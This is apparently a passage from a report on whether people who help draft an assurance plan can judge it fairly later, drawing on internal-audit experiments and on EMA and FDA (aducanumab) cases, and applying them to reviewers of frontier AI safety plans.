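Accounting researchers have run experiments on the self-review threat that resemble the position of a plan's co-author more closely than the experiments with Lego or imaginary investments do. Most of the participants were internal auditors, who check how their own organisation manages its risks. Like many reviewers of assurance plans, internal auditors both advise and judge. They advise managers on controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors and fraud, and later assess whether those controls are good enough. Their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), has included both kinds of work in its definition of internal auditing since 1999.

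### Auditors who took part in the design

*The Standard of Objectivity for Internal Auditors* (Plumlee, 1985) is an early study of the problem, and its subtitle refers to "memory and bias effects". Memory could mislead even a reviewer who has no wish to defend the plan, because people who helped draft it remember what each provision was for. In the invented example, a co-author might recall everyone agreeing that the testers should keep looking for better prompts, and read the plan as requiring this even though nobody had written it into the text. A fresh reviewer has only the text, and so is more likely to notice the gap. The co-author would probably admit the mistake once somebody pointed out the omission.

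Church and Schneider (1992), in *Internal Auditor Involvement In Internal Control System Design*, tested whether internal auditors who help design a control system become reluctant to find fault with it. They found that auditors who had taken part in the design stayed objective, contrary to what research on decision making had suggested.

This result counts against the view that co-authorship compromises reviewers, because a plan's co-author has nearly the same task of finding fault with a system they helped design. But the experiment may have found no difference because it was too small to detect one, so the result doesn't rule out a modest effect.

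Brody and Kaplan (1996) studied escalation of commitment among internal auditors and found that those who had made an initial decision tended to keep it.

The two studies may not conflict, since they involved different kinds of participation. Making a decision means taking a position that can't later be changed without a visible reversal, whereas helping design a system means contributing work to it. If this explains the results, a reviewer who approves a plan would be at greater risk than one who drafts part of it. But two experiments by different researchers are weak evidence for that conclusion, and many reviewers help draft the plans they approve.

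### Advice that bears on the fault

The experiment most like the review of an assurance plan concerns advice. Internal auditors often help a company's managers assess its controls over financial reporting. If a control is deficient, somebody has to decide whether the deficiency is a material weakness, which roughly means that a significant error in the accounts might not be prevented or caught in time.

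*Do Consulting Services Performed by Internal Auditors Influence Their Subsequent Assessments* (Gramling, Schneider and Bhaskar, 2018) compared internal auditors who had provided consulting services with others who had not. Those who had provided them were less likely to conclude that a deficiency was a material weakness, but only when the deficiency was directly related to their advice.

The auditors were judging a deficiency that someone had already identified, so they could not overlook it, but they could still call it minor. A plan's co-author could likewise readily agree that the plan should have required more prompting, but treat this as an improvement for next year rather than a reason to withdraw the claim of inability. Reviewers would have to grade how serious each flaw was as well as list the flaws, because a list alone would not show this difference in judgment.

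The deficiencies unrelated to the advice help separate commitment from familiarity, because familiarity should make an auditor lenient about all of a manager's deficiencies. Gramling and colleagues found leniency only where the auditor's own advice was involved. This is the pattern reviewer commitment would produce, so it is the most relevant positive result in the auditing research.

In a real company, an adviser may have good reason to consider a deficiency less serious, because they know of other controls that would catch the same error. That explanation is less plausible in an experiment, where participants depend on the case materials for their facts.

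Gramling and colleagues claim only "some evidence" for their finding. Their caution is justified because their samples were fairly small and a somewhat high proportion of participants failed the manipulation checks, although the researchers say several earlier studies had similar rates. A manipulation check is a question that tests whether participants noticed the feature of the case that the experimenters varied. Auditors who didn't notice that they had supposedly given the advice are unlikely to feel committed to it. Keeping them in the analysis tends to hide a real effect, but removing them shrinks an already small sample and may leave groups that are no longer comparable.

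The least secure part of the finding is that the effect was limited to related deficiencies, because a small sample could easily miss a weaker effect on unrelated ones. A reviewer who advised on the hacking tests may therefore not be completely impartial about the rest of the plan. Gramling and colleagues suggest that internal auditors who have given advice may want to limit the assurance work they do on matters directly related to it, which would leave them free to assess other things.

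### Taking a client's side

Advisers can also be biased because they want their client to do well, whether or not they have any earlier work to defend. Brody, Haynes and White (2014), in *The impact of audit reforms on objectivity*, tested for this using a company acquisition. Auditors acting as consultants to either the buyer or the seller judged how likely it was that some of the inventory was obsolete. A buyer would prefer a finding that it was obsolete, since writing down the inventory helps to negotiate a lower price, and a seller would prefer the opposite.

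Internal auditors rated obsolescence as more likely when they were consulting for the buyer than for the seller. In a separate experiment, external auditors, who come from outside the company to check its accounts, gave objective assessments whichever side they were advising.

None of these auditors had helped choose the inventory or written an earlier opinion on it, so the internal auditors' bias can't have come from defending their own work. The buyers' consultants were also more critical. An adviser who takes a client's side will be lenient or harsh depending on what the client wants, so a reviewer working for a suspicious customer might be too hard on a good plan.

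*The Impact of Consulting Services on Audit Quality* describes how a reviewer could behave this way out of habit, without feeling loyal to the client. Consultants get hired again by cooperating with a company's managers, but auditors also serve the investing public and must sometimes set managers' preferences aside. Someone used to cooperating as a consultant might keep doing so as an auditor. Weeks of joint drafting could establish the same habit in a frontier AI evaluator before any results arrive.

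A reviewer who approves a weak plan they helped write could be protecting the plan, the client or both. Researchers could separate these biases by having a rival developer adopt the same plan, since only a reviewer committed to the text would have a reason to protect it there.

### Reporting a breakdown

Auditors may also recognise that their own work has failed and keep quiet about it. *Internal Audit Involvement in Enterprise Risk Management* (De Zwaan, Stewart and Subramaniam, 2011) investigated this possibility with 117 certified internal auditors in Australia. Enterprise risk management means handling all of an organisation's main risks under one system. The paper cites Plumlee and two later studies for the concern that consulting on such a system threatens auditors' objectivity through self-review, social pressure and familiarity.

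Each participant read about Alpha, a fictional construction company, and its chief internal auditor, Tim. One of Tim's staff discovers a serious breakdown in the risk procedures for contract specifications. Company policy requires Tim to report the breakdown to the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees auditors, but he could quietly fix the procedures instead. The external auditors are less likely to find the breakdown because it isn't financial. It could also affect the performance assessments of the people involved.

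In one version Tim had championed the risk management system, developed its overall strategy and told the risk officer, Sam, which procedures to adopt, insisting on several cheaper ones. In the other version Tim evaluated and reported on risk management, while Sam and the general manager made the final decisions. Participants rated how likely Tim was to report the breakdown, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 9 (highly likely).

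The average was 7.19 when Tim had little involvement and 5.17 when he was heavily involved. (The paper's prose reverses these averages, but its table and conclusion support the order given here.) The gap is nearly one standard deviation, which is large for this kind of research. It persisted when the researchers excluded participants with little experience of auditing, management or risk management.

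Participants also disagreed more about the heavily involved Tim. The standard deviation of their ratings was 2.55 for him and 1.68 for the other Tim. Evidently, quite a few thought he would still do the right thing.

#### Expectation and conduct

These figures are the auditors' expectations about Tim. De Zwaan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not test whether involvement actually impairs objectivity. They asked about Tim because people tend to answer sensitive questions more honestly when asked about somebody else.

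The expectations still deserve some weight. Participants had worked as internal auditors for more than 12 years on average, and 88% had been managers. Each saw only one version of the story, so they couldn't compare the two and give the answer that seemed to be wanted. But in the version where Tim was involved, he had insisted on cheap procedures that later broke down, which gave him an obvious reason to hide the fact. Participants may have been responding to that detail more than to his involvement itself.

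In the story, Tim also has a career motive separate from reviewer commitment, since reporting the breakdown could harm his assessment. He already knows that the procedures have failed, whereas a committed reviewer may be reluctant to reach that conclusion. A reviewer of a frontier AI system could face either problem, but a rule requiring reviewers to disclose every fault they find would help only with a problem like Tim's.

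Even in the version where Tim was less involved, his evaluation report on a risk assessment toolkit had helped Sam choose the procedures for contract specifications, the area where the breakdown occurred. In the terms used for assurance plans, he had at least commented, and others had used his comments. The experiment therefore compares light involvement with heavy involvement, and its participants expected a reviewer with only light involvement to be fairly reliable. It had no version in which Tim contributed nothing, so it can't show whether light involvement did any harm.

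#### A trusted committee

De Zwaan and colleagues also varied Tim's relationship with the audit committee. In the stronger version, the committee had only independent members, met Tim privately and followed up his reports. The researchers expected the stronger committee to help even when Tim had to admit his own failure, because he could trust it to treat him fairly. It made no detectable difference. When Tim was heavily involved, the average was 5.32 with the stronger committee and 5.06 with the weaker one.

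One possible reason they suggest, but consider unlikely, is that a stronger committee may also be less tolerant of poor work, which could cancel out the benefit of trust. Participants thought neither committee was likely to discover the breakdown by itself, rating the chances at 3.83 and 3.32 out of 9. A board that depends on a co-author to report the plan's faults would be in much the same position, even if it were on excellent terms with that person.

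### Shaping a judgement and then relying on it

In Wilks's experiment, junior auditors read evidence differently when they had heard a partner's view first. Expressing a view to somebody junior may also affect the person who expresses it. Peecher, Piercey and colleagues (2010), in *The effects of a supervisor's active intervention in subordinates' judgments*, studied audit supervisors who reviewed a subordinate's judgement and then made the team's final judgement. They asked some supervisors to coach the subordinate first, and gave supervisors either a weaker or a stronger goal of reaching the client's preferred conclusion.

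The supervisors' coaching changed what their subordinates concluded, and the supervisors then used those conclusions in their own final judgements. They were therefore partly using their own opinion as if it were someone else's.

Suppose a reviewer thinks it 60% likely that a threshold is strict enough, and an analyst who gets such questions right three times out of four independently agrees. The reviewer's confidence should rise to about 82%. But if the reviewer had already talked the analyst into agreeing, the analyst's answer adds nothing, and the reviewer's confidence should stay at 60%.

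Something similar could happen when a reviewer suggests how a developer should argue that its tests resemble real attacks. Six months later, the developer submits a well-written argument along those lines. The reviewer finds it persuasive, partly because it matches what the reviewer already thought, and may count it as the developer's independent opinion. The more often a developer adopts a reviewer's suggestions, the weaker its agreement with that reviewer is as evidence.

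Peecher and colleagues found that coaching also biased supervisors more directly. The supervisors' final judgements were distorted even after the researchers accounted for the altered input from subordinates and how much the supervisors wanted to please the client. Perhaps people become more sure of a view when they explain it to somebody else.

Supervisors distorted their judgements less when they believed they knew much more than the subordinate about the technical issues. Outside reviewers of frontier AI will often lack this protection because the developer's staff usually know the model better, although an experienced evaluator may know more about testing.

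In another experiment, Peecher and colleagues examined whether auditors were aware of these effects. The auditors seemed to know that an advantage in knowledge reduces bias, but not that coaching increases it. By contrast, auditors clearly expected Tim to be less forthcoming when he was heavily involved. They appear to recognise the temptation to hide a failure, but overlook that taking part can change what they sincerely believe. A declaration of interests would therefore do more to address the temptation than the change in belief.

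### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Earlier involvement | Judgement | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church and Schneider | Internal auditors | Took part in designing a control system | Whether to find fault with the system | They stayed objective | A finding of no difference can't rule out a modest effect |
| Brody and Kaplan | Internal auditors | Made an initial decision | Whether to keep it | They tended to keep it | Concerns a decision, not a design |
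| Gramling and colleagues | Internal auditors | Gave consulting advice | Whether a deficiency was a material weakness | Less likely to say so if it was directly related to the advice | Small samples; many failed manipulation checks |
| De Zwaan and colleagues | 117 certified internal auditors | None; they read about an auditor with light or heavy involvement | How likely he was to report a breakdown | 7.19 for light involvement, 5.17 for heavy, out of 9 | Measures expectation, and adds a career motive |
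| Brody and colleagues | Internal and external auditors | Advised a buyer or a seller | How likely it was that inventory was obsolete | Internal auditors leaned towards the client; external auditors did not | Nobody judged their own earlier work |
| Peecher and colleagues | Audit teams | Supervisors coached a subordinate | The team's final judgement | Coaching biased the supervisor | Concerns a single judgement, not a design |

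Much of the disagreement could come from how close the fault is to the auditor's own contribution. If Gramling and colleagues are right that advisers protect only the part they advised on, a test of their attitude to the whole system might show very little. Suppose an auditor judges five faults, one of them in his or her own work. Averaging the five judgements would shrink an effect confined to that fault to a fifth of its size. An overall verdict on an assurance plan could hide a reviewer's bias in the same way, so it would be better to compare the judgements of co-authors and fresh reviewers section by section.

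Sample size is just as important. In the third experiment by Schultze and colleagues, responsibility changed people's evaluation of the evidence by about 0.4 standard deviations. An experimenter would need about 100 auditors in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. With 50 in each group the chance falls to about one in two, and with 30 to about one in three. It is hard to recruit that many professionals. De Zwaan and colleagues sent their questionnaire to all 300 certified internal auditors registered with the IIA in Australia, and 117 replied.

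Small samples can also make an effect look too big. With 30 people in each group, a difference has to exceed about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 0.4 standard deviations, every significant result will overstate it. Gramling and colleagues may therefore have overestimated the bias, and Church and Schneider may have missed it, since a modest bias could produce both results.

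#### Assigned and real involvement

For a fair comparison, an experimenter has to assign involvement at random and usually has to create it quickly. Peecher and colleagues asked supervisors to do some actual coaching, while De Zwaan and colleagues' participants had no involvement and only read about Tim's involvement. Neither experience resembles spending four months on a test procedure and defending it to sceptical colleagues.

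Brief or imaginary involvement probably creates less attachment than real involvement, so experiments may understate the bias. If some participants can't remember their assigned role when asked, it can't have meant much to them. But real involvement can also teach people where a procedure is weak, and a half-hour experiment leaves out this advantage too.

Observing real reviewers wouldn't by itself show whether helping to write a plan changes how they judge it, because developers don't choose their advisers at random. They may ask people who are more expert or more agreeable than others, and either quality would affect the later verdicts.

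#### Professional norms

The internal auditors in Church and Schneider's experiment may have stayed objective because their profession warns them about reviewing their own work. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) divides work on risk management into three classes. Evaluating how managers handle risks is a core role. Coaching managers, or developing a risk strategy for the board to approve, is legitimate if there are safeguards. Internal auditors should not set the organisation's risk appetite (how much risk it will accept), impose risk management processes or decide how to respond to risks.

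For an assurance plan, this would allow a reviewer to point out gaps freely and to suggest changes under safeguards. A reviewer who chose the 20% threshold would be badly placed to judge the plan later, because choosing it comes close to setting the risk appetite. The analogy is imperfect, because a regulator, unlike an internal auditor, may have the right to decide how much risk the public should bear.

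The auditors whom de Zwaan and colleagues surveyed in 2007 mostly kept to these limits. For five of the six prohibited roles, they rated their actual responsibility between 1.39 and 1.97 on average, where 1 means none and 2 means limited. Their average rating for the sixth was higher, probably because they misunderstood the wording. An earlier survey, conducted mainly in North America, had found that internal audit was primarily responsible for enterprise risk management in 36% of organisations.

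Some evidence suggests that norms, as well as job descriptions, influence judgement. When internal auditors in a laboratory experiment were reminded of their professional identity, those who identified strongly with their employer judged control weaknesses more severely than those who identified with it less. De Zwaan and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that IIA membership promotes objectivity, and warn that their certified participants may have higher standards than other internal auditors.

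Brody and colleagues ran experiments to explore whether recent audit reforms had improved objectivity. The external auditors were even-handed, as they would be if the reforms had worked. But the experiments compared two groups of professionals with different training, employers and legal risks, so the reforms are only one possible reason for the difference between them.

Norms could also make auditors look better in experiments than they are at work. An experienced auditor who recognises a test of self-review knows the approved answer and can give it without consequences when the company is imaginary. At work, the same answer may delay a project and annoy a colleague. Questions about Tim partly avoid this problem, and the answers to them were less flattering to auditors.

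Reviewers of frontier AI come from several fields, and few will have spent 12 years in a profession with rules against giving certain kinds of advice. If professional norms kept Church and Schneider's auditors objective, the result is only weak evidence that reviewers without that experience would stay objective too.

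## Medicines regulators that advise on a trial and then judge it

Medicines regulators routinely advise a company on how to test a drug and, years later, decide whether the tests were good enough. The auditing experiments could only imitate this dual role. The European agency, EMA, had to defend the arrangement in an official inquiry. The American agency, FDA, had to explain why it approved an Alzheimer's drug after working jointly with the manufacturer for a year.

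### Coordinators and rapporteurs

Two members of EMA's working party, called coordinators, lead on a company's request for advice. If the company later applies to sell the drug, EMA's committee on human medicines, which adopted the advice, appoints two of its own members as rapporteurs. Each rapporteur picks a team, assesses the trial data independently and writes a report. The whole committee then discusses the reports and votes.

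One person could be both a coordinator and a rapporteur for the same drug. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR on how the European Medicines Agency engages*, one of the two rapporteurs had also been a coordinator in about 10% of evaluations in 2017 and 2018. In one evaluation each year, both rapporteurs had. About a third of applicants had taken no advice, so no overlap was possible. Among the rest, the share was about 15%.

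EMA employees who supported the advice already worked in a different section from those who supported the evaluations. But about a fifth of the experts on the working party also sat on the committee.

### The Ombudsman's objection

The European Ombudsman investigates the conduct of EU bodies. Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on her own initiative in July 2017. Her staff assured EMA that they weren't questioning early advice as such. The European Ombudsman's *Report on the meeting with the European Medicines Agency* describes their idea as a "firewall" that would let decision-makers look at an application "with fresh eyes".

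O'Reilly published her decision two years later. She accepted that designing a trial and judging its results are different tasks, that the advice is not binding, and that overlaps were uncommon. But coordinators and rapporteurs write the drafts that everyone else discusses, so they strongly influence what the discussion is about. If the same person does both jobs, their view about how to run the trial could affect how they read the results.

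She described two reasons a rapporteur might reject a trial that he or she had recommended. Knowledge of the disease might have advanced, or the advice might not have been very good. She thought it "natural that a person who has given specific advice may be reluctant" to change position.

A regulator's advice on a trial can become outdated or be poor from the start, just as an assurance plan can be overtaken by events or never have been sufficient. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) addressed only the first problem in its defence, and that problem is easier to admit. The European Ombudsman's *Report on the second meeting with the European Medicines Agency* (2019) records EMA officials saying that the committee would reject an application that followed EMA's advice if scientific developments had made the advice outdated. It records no similar assurance about advice that was poor when EMA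 gave it.

O'Reilly didn't name any drug that EMA had misjudged, and her inquiry wasn't about a particular case. She argued from how people ordinarily behave and from what the public might reasonably suspect. Her decision is therefore good reasoning about a risk, but not evidence that assessors had been biased. She made five suggestions:

- EMA should separate advisers from assessors to the greatest extent possible.
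- The committee should consider who had been a coordinator when it appoints rapporteurs.
- At least one of the two rapporteurs should have had no prominent part in the earlier work.
- If EMA has no alternative to appointing a former adviser, it should record and publish its reasons.
- EMA should attach a log of the early work, naming the experts, to its public report on each drug.

These suggestions would not fully separate advice from assessment. The committee that votes on a drug has also adopted the advice on its trial, and O'Reilly did not propose changing that. In the terms used for assurance plans, she wanted to keep drafters out of the lead assessing roles but let approvers take part in the assessment. That is probably reasonable at EMA, where more than 30 people share the approval and companies were making 500 to 600 requests for advice a year. It would be less reasonable where one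 official approves one plan.

### The case for keeping the same experts

Nobody in this dispute wanted EMA to stop giving advice. *Early, transparent dialogue between regulators and the companies developing new medicines* (2017), a statement from EFPIA, the European pharmaceutical industry federation, calls such guidance an essential part of drug development. Nearly all the national regulators and industry bodies that answered O'Reilly's consultation thought EMA's existing safeguards were adequate.

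Their best argument was that experts are scarce. For a rare disease or a new type of gene therapy, only a handful of people in Europe may know the disease, understand trials and satisfy the rules on conflicts of interest. Keeping one of them out of either job could make the advice or the assessment worse, and either would harm patients. The European Patients' Forum's *Comments Ombudsman Inquiry on EMA pre-submission activities* makes this point, although the Forum agreed with O'Reilly's principle and wanted separate experts for the two jobs. It thought that insisting on complete separation could harm the quality of each.

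Having the same people advise on a trial and later evaluate it also has advantages. EURORDIS (2019), which represents rare-disease patients, pointed out that a long time passes between the two stages, and that people who take part in both can explain the context of the advice. A new rapporteur might call a trial weak because it had 40 patients and no placebo group, while the former coordinator would remember that there were no more patients to recruit. The European Medicines Agency (2017) said that early knowledge of a product makes the later assessment more efficient. Both are right, but a former coordinator could explain the context to a new rapporteur without writing the assessment.

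EMA relied most on collective decisions. Its officials told the European Ombudsman that more than 30 experts review each opinion and that a rapporteur's vote counts no more than anyone else's. EMA also showed that the committee sometimes disagrees with its rapporteurs. This should protect patients from a rapporteur who openly defends bad advice. It gives less protection if a rapporteur sincerely thinks an objection is minor and gives it only two lines in the report, which shapes what the other members discuss. Wilks's auditors read the evidence differently once they had heard a senior colleague's view. But in most of the overlapping cases the second rapporteur had not been a coordinator, so the committee had at least one report from someone with less to defend.

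EMA's workload also suggests that its coordinators may not be very attached to their advice. With two coordinators for each of 500 to 600 requests a year, each member of the working party would have handled roughly 30 to 50. Someone that busy may feel little need to defend comments made four years ago. An evaluator who spends months on one AI developer's plan has much more opportunity to become attached to it.

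A shortage of experts explains less of the overlap than EMA implied. A rapporteur's earlier work as a coordinator was "not necessarily" a factor in the appointment, so EMA was finding two uninvolved rapporteurs for about 90% of evaluations without particular effort. In some of the other 10%, the only suitable expert may have already been involved. EMA could show how many by publishing its reasons for each exception, as O'Reilly suggested.

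### What EMA changed

EMA's director, Guido Rasi, resisted at first, writing in 2017 that no single person has the final say on a medicine. *EMA to Implement Ombudsman's Recommendations on Avoiding Bias* (Mezher, 2019) reports that Rasi accepted the Ombudsman's suggestions in November 2019. He promised to keep a record of experts who had played a prominent part in giving advice, revise the procedure for appointing rapporteurs, and publish the coordinators' names in a log.

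The formal appointment rules changed five years later. The European Medicines Agency's *Procedural advice on CHMP/CAT/PRAC rapporteur/co-rapporteur appointment principles, objective criteria and methodology* (2025), which replaced a 2014 version, cites the Ombudsman's decision as a reason for the revision. In principle, someone who has been a coordinator for a product should now not be its rapporteur. EMA can make an exception if nobody else has comparable expertise, but only for one of the two rapporteurs.

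The change has therefore lasted as a written rule, and EMA may have been following it before 2025. Only a new count of overlaps would show how often EMA uses the exception. The pool of advisers has probably not grown much. The European Medicines Agency's *Scientific Advice Working Party* lists 36 members, but ten come from other committees, which leaves 26, compared with 24 in 2017.

The rule is also narrower than O'Reilly's suggestion, because it covers only coordinators, while she was concerned about anyone with a prominent role in the early work. Under PRIME, EMA's scheme for promising drugs that treat conditions with no satisfactory treatment, the agency appoints a rapporteur several years earlier than usual to guide the company. That rapporteur need not be a coordinator, so the same person could help shape a drug's development and later assess the drug without breaking the rule. EMA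 is also trying out a single rapporteur for some biosimilars, which are close copies of existing biological medicines. If that rapporteur is a former coordinator, there is no second rapporteur to provide a fresh view.

### What EMA's approval figures can show

EMA told O'Reilly that 15% of the companies that followed its advice failed to win approval, compared with 25% overall. This comparison understates the difference between those companies and the rest, because the 25% includes both groups. If half of all applicants followed the advice, 35% of the others would have failed.

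It is also unclear what EMA counted as a failure. In 2018 it issued 84 positive opinions and five negative ones, a failure rate of under 6%. The 25% presumably includes withdrawn applications or comes from other years. Companies may withdraw an application because an assessor has found a serious fault, or for business reasons.

As with EMA's figures for 2008 to 2012, better trials, better companies and lenient assessors could all produce a gap like this.

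The overlap figures put a rough limit on how much former coordinators could have contributed to the ten-point gap. If they were rapporteurs for 15% of the applications that followed EMA's advice, and all of those had succeeded, the other 85% would have needed a failure rate of 17.6% to bring the average to 15%. On these assumptions, former coordinators account for less than three points of the gap. The calculation may combine figures from different years, and it leaves out any loyalty the committee as a whole has to its own advice. But individual rapporteurs' commitment is unlikely to be the main reason companies that follow advice do better.

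A better test would compare the two rapporteurs on the same application. In most overlapping evaluations, one had coordinated the advice and the other had not. Researchers could remove the names from the two reports and have outside experts record each objection to the trial's design and how serious the rapporteur considered it. Because both rapporteurs assessed the same trial by the same company, the quality of the trial or company should affect both reports equally. If the rapporteur who coordinated the advice was committed to it, that rapporteur's report would be milder than the other, particularly on points the advice covered.

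Some rapporteurs are probably lenient with every drug, so the researchers should also look at how the same people assessed drugs they had not advised on. They would still have to work out which of the two reports was right.

Comparing approval rates would take too long. Even if former coordinators reduced the failure rate from 15% to 5%, a very large effect, researchers would need about 140 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At about nine overlaps a year, that would take more than 15 years. The reports contain far more information than the final verdicts. EMA's promised logs would help identify the right cases, but researchers would also need each rapporteur's original report, written before the committee discussed it.

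### Aducanumab

FDA's work on aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, went far beyond advice. The drug is an antibody that removes plaques of the protein amyloid beta from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an independent analysis of the early results indicated that they would probably fail. Two months later Alfred Sandrock, Biogen's head of research, discussed findings from the trials with Billy Dunn, the director of FDA's neuroscience office, at a conference in Philadelphia. At a formal meeting in June, FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together in a working group.

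*The High Price of Aduhelm’s Approval* (2022), a staff investigation for the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between FDA and Biogen from July 2019 to July 2020. The true number is unknown because FDA kept no complete record, and an FDA reviewer said Biogen kept the notes of the working group's meetings. *USA FDA Gives Biogen Big Hand In Effort To Get Its Alzheimer’s*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reports that FDA found the drug's effectiveness in one of the trials "robust and exceptionally persuasive" and advised Biogen that it was reasonable to apply. Biogen completed its application in July 2020.

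FDA sometimes agrees on a trial's design with a company in advance, but this working group started after the trials, which began in 2015, had stopped. The equivalent for an AI system would be a reviewer who helps the developer write its safety case from test results they can both already see. That is arguably riskier than helping to write an evaluation plan, because people who know the results can see which analysis would favour approval.

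#### A briefing document with two authors

In November 2020 FDA asked a panel of outside experts whether the evidence supported approval. The company and FDA normally write separate briefing documents for such meetings, but this time they wrote one together. FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs and in cases of broad consensus.

FDA showed Biogen drafts of its responses to the company's arguments. On 9 October it asked Biogen to take a paragraph that FDA had drafted and move it into Biogen's section, and the final document included the change. Panel members would have taken that paragraph as the company's view. If FDA then agreed with it, the panel was reading the same opinion twice, much like the supervisors who relied on judgements they had coached.

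FDA's reviewers disagreed. Its biostatisticians, who check whether a trial's data support the claimed effect, had concerns about Biogen's data and the analyses done after the trials stopped. They learned of the joint document when they received a draft two to three days before their comments were due, at least a month after others had begun writing it. FDA's internal review found that the document did not give equal weight to the two sides and seemed to favour approval.

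None of the 11 panel members recommended approval. They praised the statistical review, which had found many holes in the data, according to Alzforum's *FDA Advisory Committee Throws Cold Water on Aducanumab Filing*. The panel members were the closest this case had to fresh reviewers, and a slanted document had failed to persuade them. But they were uneasy about how closely FDA had worked with Biogen, and that may have made them more critical. Janet Woodcock, then FDA's acting commissioner, suggested that seeing the agency disagree internally in public could have influenced them, according to Pink Sheet's *Woodcock Attributes Aduhelm Approval Controversy To ‘Process Problems’*.

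#### A different argument for approval

In April 2021 an internal council of FDA experts also gave unfavourable feedback. Within three weeks, FDA told Biogen that it was considering accelerated approval instead, which allows a company to rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. FDA would then need to be satisfied only that aducanumab removed plaque and that removing plaque would probably help, rather than that the drug had slowed patients' decline.

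Dunn had told the panel in November that FDA was not using amyloid in this way, and the agency's 2018 guidance said there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for doing so. FDA did not consult the panel again, but it told the House committees that it had since considered data from three drug programmes, including some data that were not available in November.

Senior officials met on 26 April. Most supported accelerated approval, but the director of biostatistics objected that the evidence was insufficient for any type of approval. FDA approved the drug on 7 June. In explaining the decision, FDA maintained that it had considered a wide range of views from inside and outside the agency.

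The reviewers' change of argument proves little about their motives, because some of the data were new and new data can justify a new argument. A critic might still see escalation of commitment, since the reviewers kept their conclusion and found another argument for it. The change would be more suspicious if the same reviewers had already had the data and thought them inadequate.

### The dissenters had been in the working group

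Some reviewers who saw the drug's weaknesses had also worked with Biogen at first, so contact with the company does not by itself explain why others supported the drug. According to a footnote in the congressional staff report, the biostatisticians were originally in the working group. They raised concerns about the analyses, and from about October 2019 they received no more invitations to its meetings. The group also did not consult them on the final details of the statistical models.

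The statisticians had reached a critical view before then, despite working with Biogen for about three months. In September one of them told an internal meeting that the data did not provide substantial evidence of effectiveness.

By the time of the approval, the main critics were outside the working group because they had been critical. Comparing insiders with outsiders at that point would exaggerate the effect of working with the company. A working group can become more favourable to a drug without any member changing their mind, because the doubters leave. Detecting this would require a record of who had left, when, and what they had said beforehand, as well as a list of who signed the final document.

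It is also unclear whether the joint work made the neuroscience office enthusiastic. Dunn thought that one of the trials might be "a home run", and FDA's internal review gave this as a reason for working closely with Biogen. The House committees object that FDA had agreed to the working group before anyone had done the analyses needed to support such a view. If Dunn was already enthusiastic in June 2019, his belief may have led to the joint work rather than resulted from it. A year of meetings could still have made it harder for him to change his mind, but nobody wrote down how confident he was at the start.

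#### Two investigations and Biogen's reply

The internal review followed complaints from the consumer group Public Citizen, which argued in its *Letter to the FDA Regarding the Review of Biogen’s BLA for Aducanumab* (2020) that an objective review of the data did not support the agency's enthusiasm. FDA officials examined the available records, interviewed six people and finished their report on 30 May 2021, eight days before the agency approved the drug.

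They concluded that FDA's contacts with Biogen before the application had been appropriate, given the need for Alzheimer's treatments. But they also found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects", that FDA should have dealt with the scientific dispute earlier, and that it should not have used a joint document while its reviewers disagreed. FDA's Office of Medical Policy carried out the review, and its director had supported accelerated approval the month before. The review covered FDA's contacts with Biogen, not the merits of the approval, but the office was still not a fully disinterested judge of its colleagues.

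The congressional staff, who took 18 months and reviewed more than 500,000 pages, were much harsher and called the approval process "rife with irregularities". Both investigations found serious faults in procedure, but could not establish that the neuroscience office would have reached a different conclusion if it had worked less closely with Biogen.

Biogen denied wrongdoing. Drug Discovery & Development's *Why FDA’s approval of aducanumab was unprecedented* quotes a letter in which Sandrock welcomed a formal review of the company's dealings with FDA. After the congressional report, Biogen said it "stands by the integrity of the actions we have taken", Alzforum reported. Woodcock also defended the decision. She called the evidence "very, very solid" and attributed the concerns about the decision to problems with the process.

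### Other pressures on the decision

More than six million Americans had Alzheimer's, the Alzheimer's Association urged FDA to approve aducanumab, and patients spoke movingly at the panel's meeting. Even an official who had never met anyone from Biogen might have felt this pressure to approve the drug.

The heads of FDA's biologics and cancer centres also backed the approval at the April meeting. They did not run the neuroscience office, which had worked with Biogen, so attachment to the joint analysis is a less likely explanation for their support. They may have trusted that office's recommendation, given more weight to patients' lack of alternatives, or found the newer data convincing.

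The two sides within FDA also had different training. A statistician's job is to check whether an apparent benefit could be due to chance or the choice of analysis, while a neurologist may worry more about denying patients a drug that might work. The two sides could have disagreed about aducanumab even if neither had ever spoken to Biogen. After a year of frequent meetings, the neuroscience staff may simply have come to trust the company's people.

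To separate these influences, FDA would have needed written verdicts on the same data from neurologists and statisticians who had worked with Biogen and from others in both professions who hadn't. Instead, the neurologists stayed in the working group and the statisticians were dropped from it. The drug's later commercial failure doesn't help either, since a drug can fail in the market after a fair review and a biased reviewer can approve one that works. Medicare restricted coverage of the drug to patients in approved studies, and Pink Sheet's *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?* links to a report that Biogen planned to withdraw the licence.

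## Bringing in a reviewer who did not write the plan

The obvious remedy for reviewer commitment is to bring in people who, like FDA's outside panel on aducanumab, have no earlier judgement to defend.

A board or regulator could replace the co-author, so that only a newcomer judges the results. It could instead keep the co-author and add a newcomer, as the European Ombudsman proposed for EMA's pairs of rapporteurs. It could also have this newcomer study the plan and the evidence and record a verdict before seeing the co-author's opinion.

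Replacing the co-author removes the commitment most completely, but it also loses the co-author's knowledge of the plan. Adding a newcomer keeps that knowledge, but it means paying two people and settling their disagreements. Withholding the co-author's opinion from the newcomer for a few weeks costs little extra and prevents it from influencing how the newcomer reads the evidence, the way the partner's view did in Wilks's experiment.

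### How many flaws a second look would miss

Some simple arithmetic shows how much could depend on this choice. Suppose a reviewer misses a serious flaw 40% of the time. A co-author who checks 100 plans before signing, each with one such flaw, will miss 40 of the flaws. When the results arrive, somebody looks at the plans again. The chance that a flaw survives both looks is:

chance that the first look misses it × chance that the second look misses it too

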